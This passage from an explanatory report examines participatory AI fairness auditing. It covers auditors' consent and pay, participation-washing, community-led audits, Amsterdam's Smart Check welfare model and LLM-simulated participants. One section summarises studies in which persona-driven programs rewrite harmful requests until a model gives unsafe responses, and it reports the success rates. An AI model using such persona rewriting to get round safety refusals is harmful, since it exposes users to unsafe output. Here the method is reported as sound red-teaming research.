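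Fiona was moderating content, and someone auditing a model for fairness might see much less of such material. But red-teaming and toxicity labelling also require people to read or produce abuse, sometimes about their own group. Deng and colleagues warn of similar long-term psychological harm to user auditors, though they did not measure it. Another interviewee, who labels mental health conversations, can refuse any session she finds too hard and get a different one. That option would have helped Fiona more than the samples did, because people cannot consent in advance to material that nobody has described to them.

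People may also object to the purpose of the work. A former Mechanical Turk worker stopped labelling photographs of border crossings when she realised the results might serve something she disagreed with. She said most workers skip long consent forms because "time is money". Organisers could shorten the forms and pay people for the time spent reading them.

People who contribute expertise to audits often go unpaid. Deng and colleagues paid industry practitioners $35 an hour to talk about audits, while Munarini paid nothing to participants who were drafting criteria for one. Munarini had little funding, but a large company that relies on volunteers has less excuse. Nine of the 12 practitioners hoped that user-led audits would attract people with the right identities or knowledge, and one compared this to how Wikipedia attracts editors. Volunteers may value the freedom to choose what they investigate,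 but the company would still receive free knowledge that it had been unable to recruit.

### Participation without power

Consultation can also lend a system legitimacy without giving the people consulted any control over it. Sloane and colleagues criticised this in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, and critics now commonly call it "participation-washing". In Mushkani's summary of the critique, communities supply data or legitimacy but gain no influence over decisions and no benefit.

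Weak participation can still find real faults, as the Hawaiian teachers did without any authority over ChatGPT. But an organisation can hold the same workshop, ignore the main objection and then cite the workshop as evidence of public support. A practitioner in the industry study observed that the format of an audit encourages this. When developers lead an audit, they ask users to look for mistakes in a product and give them no opportunity to say that the product should not exist.

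Critics and defenders of participation largely agree on what would make it meaningful. Ajmani and colleagues describe a ladder of three conditions, each depending on the one below: people understand what they are joining, they can refuse, and they can shape the outcome. By this standard, Fiona's signature was not meaningful consent, because she did not know what she would see. Mushkani proposes that any project claiming to be participatory record, at a minimum, the stage at which people took part, who they were, which decisions they could influence and how their input reached those decisions. An outsider could then tell a consultation about button colours from one about whether to launch.

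Another response is to take control of the audit away from the developer. *Community-led AI Audits*, by Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum, presents the method of the Eticas Foundation, a Spanish auditing organisation. Auditors and an affected community choose a system together, map the people and institutions involved, work out what data they can lawfully obtain and design the study. They then collect and analyse the data and draft recommendations. Eticas advises agreeing at the outset how the community will use the results, for example in a lawsuit or a campaign to change policy.

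The company does not have to cooperate. Under EU data protection law, people can request a copy of the personal data a company holds about them and then donate it to the auditor. In three audits, community organisations provided things that Eticas could not easily have obtained alone:

- **RisCanvi**, which estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. A prisoners' rights group, Iridia, identified the people to interview, built trust and conducted the interviews. Prisoners turned out to know the least about the system, and prison staff did not feel able to contradict its ratings.
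- **Azul**, an insurer's tool that scans a customer's face to estimate age, smoking status and body mass index, and sets a life insurance price. Cedown Jerez, a Down syndrome organisation, recruited people with the condition to provide test data.
- **Ride-hailing apps**, whose prices and service might be worse in Roma settlements. Fundación Secretariado Gitano, a Roma organisation, supplied the settlements' locations, which official records lack.

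These examples are strong evidence that the communities were partners in the audits, but weaker evidence that they led them. The people with Down syndrome mainly contributed data, which is closer to "consult" than to "own" on Delgado and colleagues' scale. The account comes from Eticas itself and describes what the communities contributed, but not whether the audited systems changed. A community that is independent of the developer can ask whatever it wants, but it still needs a court, a regulator or public pressure to force the developer to fix the system.

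### Amsterdam's Smart Check

People who would be subject to Smart Check, Amsterdam's model for screening welfare applications, objected to it before its launch, and the city later published enough data for outsiders to check what happened. The model used 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits, to select applications for investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit applicants at home, and more than half of their investigations find no wrongdoing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors among those it did investigate.

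From late 2021, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022 the council called for the experiment to stop, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The council argued that the model affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, screening 1,600 applications would mean processing the personal data of about 1,550 honest applicants to look for 50 dishonest ones. The city was looking for serious mistakes as well as fraud.

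openresearch.amsterdam, which gives the city's side, lists two further objections. The council considered it discriminatory to treat age as a risk factor, and it criticised the lack of transparency and democratic control. The city removed age and other potentially discriminatory variables, but carried on with the project.

The first bias test of Amsterdam's welfare fraud algorithm went badly. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures. An applicant is "wrongly flagged" if their flagged application did not need investigation.

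| Measure for the original model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of flagged applicants | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who did not need investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The city chose the second measure, reasoning that each group should bear an equal share of unjustified investigations. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were 1.3 times as likely to be wrongly flagged. But the last row is more relevant to someone whose application was in order, and there the ratio was 1.7. The gap is smaller on the city's measure because only about 40% of the non-Dutch applications in the data were in order, compared with 53% of the Dutch ones. In the third row the gap is reversed, because flags on Dutch applicants were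 more often wrong. The Glasgow studies asked members of the public to choose between measures like these, whereas in Amsterdam the city chose.

The city then reweighted the training data. Among past applications that had needed investigation, it gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western ones, and did the reverse among applications that had been in order. This nearly closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants on the chosen measure, but widened a gap the city had not tested for, between full-time parents and other applicants.

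In mid-2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and the bias reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to work better overall than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. But Lighthouse Reports found that the number of investigations rose, with almost no improvement in how often they uncovered a problem. Lighthouse's account is easier to check because it published figures by group, although the city calculated those figures and could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. The model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications.

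In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not rule out discrimination. The city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on consultants.

The Participation Council got the outcome it wanted, but its advice did not decide the matter. The city acted on the council's objection to certain variables, which it could accommodate within the project, but overrode its objection to the project itself. The city stopped the project only when its own measurements showed bias. If the pilot had shown equal error rates, the city would probably have continued, even though the council's argument about proportionality would have been just as strong.

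Stopping did not make the process fair either. Human caseworkers took over again, and the city's tests had found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. One of the data scientists called the decision a return to a biased process. Responding to the same point, Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, said its members had always considered the old process discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living, burdensome paperwork and officials' distrust of claimants, which a better model would not have changed.

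The public record on Smart Check is out of date. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, last changed in September 2025, marks the model as out of use but still lists more equal treatment and better accuracy among its advantages, as it did before the pilot.

### Legal duties to consult

European law encourages consultation more than it requires it. The passage of the EU AI Act that Kallina and colleagues quote, on the "promotion of stakeholders' participation", comes from a chapter on voluntary codes of conduct. Article 27 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires public bodies and some companies to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must identify the groups it is likely to affect, but the article does not require them to consult those groups. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation goes slightly further. An organisation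 that must assess the risks of processing personal data must also seek the views of the people concerned, but only "where appropriate".

Local rules can give people a firmer right to be heard. A by-law of Amsterdam's city government let the Participation Council give early advice on policy proposals, whether or not the city had asked for it (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2015). The council could therefore formally oppose Smart Check but not block it. The city later repealed the by-law (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The repeal was proposed a few weeks after the pilot ended, but the timing alone does not show that the two are connected. Amsterdam now has another advisory council on welfare, with at least six of its maximum of 12 seats reserved for benefit clients or representatives of their organisations (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam*, 2025).

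## AI assistants and simulated participants

When the right people are hard to recruit, or the material would distress them, auditors can give some of the work to a language model. The model can help a person audit, for example by suggesting tests or drafting reports. It can also replace the person, as a simulated participant told to answer as a blind person or a surgeon would. *RealCompanion* (2026) describes panels of simulated consumers as routine in commercial market research.

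### How one system divides the work

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) present Human-Agent Audit Collaboration (HAAC), which adds AI helpers to WeAudit's workflow. In 15 sessions with three industry practitioners, they worked out how to divide the tasks between people and AI.

| Task | Who does it | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Choose what to test | Person, with AI help | A scenario generator proposes messages, which the auditor can send, edit or ignore |
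| Read each response and decide whether to continue | Person alone | |
| Identify failures | Person, with AI help | A detector flags possible failures with a category and a severity, and the auditor confirms or dismisses them |
| Write the report | Person, with AI help | A report generator writes a draft, which the auditor can edit before submitting |
| Combine reports | AI alone | A synthesizer groups them by type of test, failure and product |
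| Decide which failures matter | Person alone | |

The team tried HAAC on a shopping assistant it had set up for the study. Bias was one of eight kinds of failure, which also included unsafe recommendations, invented product details and ignoring a shopper's budget, so the results are more about auditing in general than about fairness. HAAC can suggest comparing the responses to shoppers who make the same request but differ in one characteristic. However, that comparison takes more than one message, and the version in the main experiment was designed mainly for single messages.

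Seventy-one students at an American university, most of them new to red-teaming, spent 12 minutes looking for failures without AI help and 12 minutes with it. About half had the help first.

| | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent by all students | 248 | 310 |
| Messages that students judged successful | 11 | 51 |
| Mean success rate per student | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Distinct strategies per student | 2.5 | 3.3 |
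| Kinds of failure per student | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Messages rated high or critical in severity | 14% | 43% |
| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

The gain was uneven. Thirty students had a higher success rate with help, six had a lower one, and 35 had no successes either way. The small increase in kinds of failure was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

As a group, the students had already tried every strategy and covered every kind of failure without help. With the suggestions, more students used these strategies, but the group gained no new ones. This is useful to a company with few auditors, but matters less when the aim is to find a harm that only one person in a large group would notice.

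### Better tests or more lenient verdicts?

A message counted as a success if the student ultimately judged that it had produced a failure, and nobody else checked that judgment. The AI help could therefore have raised the success rate either by improving the tests or by making students more willing to call a response a failure.

The detector flagged 275 of the 310 messages. At the unassisted rate of 4.4%, students would have had about 14 successes on 310 messages, so the help added about 37. If students changed their verdict because of the flag on 37 of the 275 flagged messages, or about one in seven, that alone would explain the increase.

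Messages that students wrote themselves succeeded 12.9% of the time when help was available and 4.4% when it was not. Students may have learned from the suggestions, as some of them said, but more lenient verdicts would produce the same pattern. Park and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that experts judge the conversations without knowing which ones involved AI help.

Students' failure categories matched the detector's on 264 of the 275 flagged messages (96%), and their severity ratings matched on 81%. However, the students accepted only 51 messages as successes, so these matches do not show near-total reliance on the detector. At least 213 messages are therefore recorded with the detector's failure category even though the student judged that the test had not succeeded.

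Students may have left the detector's label in place without thinking. They may also have used the labels to rate the risk they were testing rather than what happened, since even without help they rated 35 messages high or critical but counted only 11 successes. Either way, a developer who counted the labels would report about five times as many failures as one who counted the verdicts.

The evidence of over-reliance is clearer in the reports. Students submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports without changing a word. One said of working with AI that "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". The study did not measure accuracy, so the unedited drafts may still have been accurate. But industry reviewers had valued WeAudit's reports partly for the users' own explanations of who might be harmed, and an unedited draft contains one only if the auditor supplied it earlier.

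The scenario generator left students more to do. Twenty-one ignored its suggestions, 33 sent only suggested messages and 17 sent both suggested messages and their own. Twenty-four said it helped them think of tests they might otherwise have missed, while six said it drew them towards its own style. Park and colleagues distinguish between help that gives people something to think about and help that replaces part of their thinking. They did not test the safeguard of hiding the detector's flags until the auditor has recorded a verdict.

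Four practitioners who reviewed the results wanted to audit the helpers too. One said that generated tests can "converge upon averages". The helpers and the shopping assistant all ran on versions of Google's Gemini 2.5, so the suggested tests and the detector's flags could both miss a bias that this model fails to recognise. The practitioners also wanted to rerun a successful test after a fix, and HAAC's saved conversations are a step towards that.

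### Simulated identities compared with real people

A model can fully replace human participants only if it can predict what they would say. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested this in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* with 3,200 people in the United States, covering 16 identities defined by race, gender, race and gender combined, age or disability. Participants answered questions in their own words on topics including what life is like as a member of the group, political issues such as immigration, and whether particular comments are toxic. In July and August 2023, the team put the same questions to GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and two small open models, Llama 2 and Wizard Vicuna, instructing them to speak from the perspective of each identity.

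The researchers expected models to describe a group as outsiders see it. Authors rarely mention their own identity, so text that names a group is often written by other people. To test this, the team also asked people outside each group to answer as if they belonged to it. It then compared the three sets of answers:

1. It removed explicit identity words and turned every answer into an embedding.
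2. For each of 100 model answers, it measured the distance to the closest answer from a real member of the group (d_in) and to the closest imitation by an outsider (d_out).
3. It tested whether the average of d_in − d_out differed from zero. A positive average means that the model sounds more like the outsiders.

Five other measures used shared words, average distances or a five-point summary of each answer. With four models, that made 24 comparisons for the question about life as a group member and 48 for the two political questions. The table shows in how many of these the model was significantly closer to the outsiders.

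| Simulated identity | Life as a group member (of 24) | Political questions (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |

The six measures overlap, so the result of 23 out of 24 is weaker evidence than 23 separate experiments would be. The examples are easier to interpret. When asked to discuss immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 focused on being unable to see the crowds at the border, as if poor eyesight shaped that person's political views.

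Wang and colleagues found no such misportrayal on labelling tasks like judging toxicity, because the assigned identity hardly changed the answers. They consider simulation less harmful for these tasks, and possibly acceptable when human labels would cost too much. But it is also less useful to a fairness audit, which recruits varied raters to learn where they disagree. Simulated raters who nearly all give the same label cannot show this.

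The second problem was flattening, where simulated members of a group resembled each other more than real members did. The team measured the variety in each set of 100 answers by the share of unusual phrases, the average distance between embeddings, the total variance of the embeddings and the number of points used on the five-point scale. All four models gave less varied answers than people on nearly every measure. The two GPT models typically used only three of the five points. Answers from simulated non-binary people often described the difficulty of having their pronouns ignored, while real participants explained that not every non-binary person uses "they".

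Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to training that rewards likely text. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the standard training loss is lowest when a model reproduces every answer, including rare ones, in its true proportion. They suspect that later training to make the GPT models behave well narrowed their answers further. But Wizard Vicuna, whose makers had removed moralising examples from its training data, also gave less varied answers than people did.

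The team tried three remedies:

- **Names instead of labels.** Prompting with a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of "Black man" often brought answers closer to those of real Black participants, with exceptions. It helped less for white identities, and a name cannot indicate that someone is blind or non-binary.
- **More randomness.** Raising GPT-4's temperature, a setting that makes less likely words more common, did not bring the variety of meaning up to the human level before the text became incoherent.
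- **Other kinds of persona.** For brainstorming, personas based on hobbies, personality types or even star signs produced at least as much variety as demographic ones. Variety alone is therefore no evidence that a model represents anyone's experience.

### Results from newer models

The models in that experiment are long out of date. In the closest recent test, *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them complete a 68-item questionnaire about work. They scored how well the simulated answers reproduced the statistical patterns in the human ones. The best model scored 0.81, about the same as a simple statistical method that used no language model (0.82), while the same employees' real answers scored 0.89.

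The simulated employees also avoided the ends of the scale. The standard deviation of one respondent's answers across the questionnaire was 0.79 points for the models and 1.19 for people. Neither telling the models to avoid this bias nor showing them examples of real answers closed the gap. This flattening is narrower than the kind Wang's team measured, because it concerns the spread within one respondent's answers rather than differences between members of a group. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė did not compare the models with outsiders' imitations, so their study cannot show whether misportrayal has diminished.

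*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) tested five models and found that simulated non-binary people described themselves in markedly less varied ways than simulated men did. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) compared two models with a national survey. Within groups defined by age and sex, the models' estimates were wrong by an average of 15 and 18 percentage points, and by about 22 when the models received only demographic details. An error of that size could easily hide a real difference between groups or create a false one.

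More capable models may not solve this, because demographics contain little of the necessary information. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, examined ten sets of human labels for qualities such as toxicity and politeness. Raters' recorded traits, which in some datasets included attitudes and habits, explained at most 11% of the variation in labels. Such traits explained 72% of the variation in votes in the 2012 US presidential election. They also found that models simulated people more accurately on questions where these traits mattered more. Success in predicting votes is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict who will find a comment offensive.

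Simulations improve when the model has more information about the individual. *Large Language Models as Simulative Agents for Neurodivergent Adult Psychometric Profiles* (2026) describes earlier work in which models predicted people's personality test results better from interviews than from demographics. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), simulated changes of opinion matched people's only when the models started from realistic opinions. Both results depended on first asking real people, which simulation was supposed to avoid.

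### Personas for red-teaming

Red-teaming requires less of a simulated person, who only has to produce a test that exposes a fault. *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) added personas to an existing program that rewrites harmful requests until a model gives an unsafe response. Some personas were experts in manipulation, and others were ordinary users, such as a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor. The researchers wrote four personas and had GPT-4o generate others to suit each request. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on six models. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

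| Personas | GPT-4o (2025 study) | Average of six models (2026 study) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 15.3% |
| Expert, written by the researchers (better of two) | 28% | 25.7% |
| Experts, generated | 23% | 22.3% |
| Ordinary users, written by the researchers | 13% and 13% | 14.3% and 13.3% |
| Ordinary users, generated | 15% | 16.0% |

Expert personas clearly helped, but ordinary-user personas, which are more relevant to a fairness audit, made little difference to the success rate. Generated ordinary-user personas produced the most varied wording, but the measure of variety is based only on how many words the requests share, so it does not capture whether they reflect different experiences.

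Success here meant any unsafe response rather than unequal treatment. In the 2025 study, GPT-4o wrote the requests, answered them and judged the answers, with no human check. The researchers acknowledge that such a judge may be unreliable on subjective matters like bias against marginalised groups. The 2026 study tested different models, but GPT-4o still wrote the requests and judged the answers.

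The 2026 study also gave 11 industry practitioners a tool for writing their own personas and editing the requests it generated. Ten wrote a persona based on themselves, and all 11 were surprised by some of the requests. One observed that most of them sounded like an outsider describing a group, a pattern Wang's team had measured in a different task. Practitioners who edited the requests more had more successes (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). With 11 people, these figures are only suggestive. Everyone also used the persona tool last, after practising with simpler methods. The researchers recommend that a community member review a persona or help write it when the stakes are high.

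### Invented stakeholders and their conflicts

Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Sees the Risk?*, went further and simulated disagreements between stakeholders. GPT-4o listed nine stakeholders, such as surgeons, patients and family members, for each of three imagined systems for medical diagnosis, self-driving vehicles and fraud detection. A risk assessment program based on language models then predicted which risks applied when the system's description mentioned each stakeholder. The team reworded every description in six ways and kept a risk only if it appeared for every version that produced any risks.

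They counted a conflict whenever a risk applied to at least one stakeholder but not all. By this measure, stakeholders conflicted over 20 of 30 risks for fraud detection, 14 of 25 for vehicles and 10 of 47 for medical diagnosis.

These rates could arise without any real difference between stakeholders. Suppose the program kept each risk for each stakeholder at random, with a probability of 10%. The chance that nine stakeholders would not all get the same result is

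1 − 0.9⁹ − 0.1⁹ ≈ 61%,

and with a probability of 3% it is about 24%. These figures are close to the published range of 21% to 66%. Comparing the results with repeated runs for the same stakeholder would show how much of the conflict is noise.

Yadav and colleagues consulted no real stakeholders and acknowledge that invented ones may miss the complexity of real situations. A hospital could still ask real surgeons and patients which of the possible conflicts on the list they recognise, but it could not cite the list as evidence that patients accept a risk.

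### The arguments for and against simulation

The most obvious argument for simulation is that a simulated opinion costs far less than a real one and is available immediately. A small organisation may not realistically be able to recruit people from dozens of groups. Two of the 11 practitioners in the PersonaTeaming study saw the tool as a low-cost substitute when human red-teamers were unavailable.

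Simulation can also spare people from writing or reading abuse. Even a partial substitute may help, since some practitioners in the PersonaTeaming study held back when a persona was written in the first person but found it easier to explore harmful content through an invented character. The protection is incomplete because someone still has to read the responses if the audit is to include a human check.

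Supporters can add that an unrealistic suggestion can still be useful, because even a crude persona can lead to a request that exposes a real fault.

The main technical objection is that a model may share the blind spots of the system it audits. Using models from different companies reduces this risk but does not remove it. These models learn from much of the same public text and may rely on the same stereotypes, as GPT-3.5-Turbo did with the community surveys.

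Polished writing can make such gaps hard to see. In *The Impostor is Among Us*, Lazik, Katins and colleagues (2025) asked 54 laypeople to compare ten user profiles written by GPT-4o with ten written by specialists in human-computer interaction. Participants found the AI-written profiles more informative and more consistent, but noticed that they tended to follow stereotypes. A product team that chose profiles by how informative they seemed could end up with the less faithful ones.

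The other objection would apply even to an accurate simulation. Wang and colleagues place simulated participants in a long history of people speaking for others. For instance, carers and relatives speaking for autistic people have often called for medical treatment, while autistic people have asked for accommodations and less stigma. A simulated participant also has no interests to defend. Amsterdam's Participation Council could publicly call for the city to stop its welfare model. A simulated council could only generate text for the officials who prompted it, and they could prompt it again if they disliked the result.

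The arguments for and against simulation often concern different uses. Those for it are strongest when researchers use a model to suggest what to investigate, and those against it are strongest when they treat the model's answer as the finding. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) similarly distinguishes testing a questionnaire on simulated respondents before people answer it from using simulated interviews as results in themselves.

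### Which uses a person can check

| What the model does | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Suggests a test | Run the test and read the response |
| Drafts a report | Compare the report with the conversation |
| Tries out a questionnaire | See how real respondents understand the questions |
| Estimates how many members of a group would object to an output | Ask members of the group |
| Chooses a fairness criterion on a group's behalf | Ask members of the group |
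| Concludes that an output offends nobody | Ask members of the group |

Even the first three checks have limits. An auditor who reads a response can tell whether a suggested test worked, but not which tests the model failed to suggest. The auditor may also need specialised knowledge. If a model proposed a maths puzzle about pineapple picking as a test, an auditor in California might approve the response that some of the Hawaiian teachers found offensive.

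When an estimate needs people's answers, an auditor could still combine a small human sample with a large simulated one and correct the simulation's average error, as in the earlier example of predicted ratings. The number of people this saves depends on how well the simulation predicts individuals. If n people would be enough without it, the best the auditor can do is

n_new = n × (1 − R²),

where R² is the share of the variation in people's answers that the simulated answers explain. An R² of 0.10, near the top of the range Hu and Collier found for labelling tasks, reduces a sample of 100 people to 90. If simulated votes did as well as the traits that explained 72% of the variation in the 2012 election, 28 people would be enough. But if an auditor wants to know what blind users think of a chatbot, and the model knows only that each of them is blind, it has nothing with which to tell them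 apart. R² is then zero, and the auditor still needs all 100.
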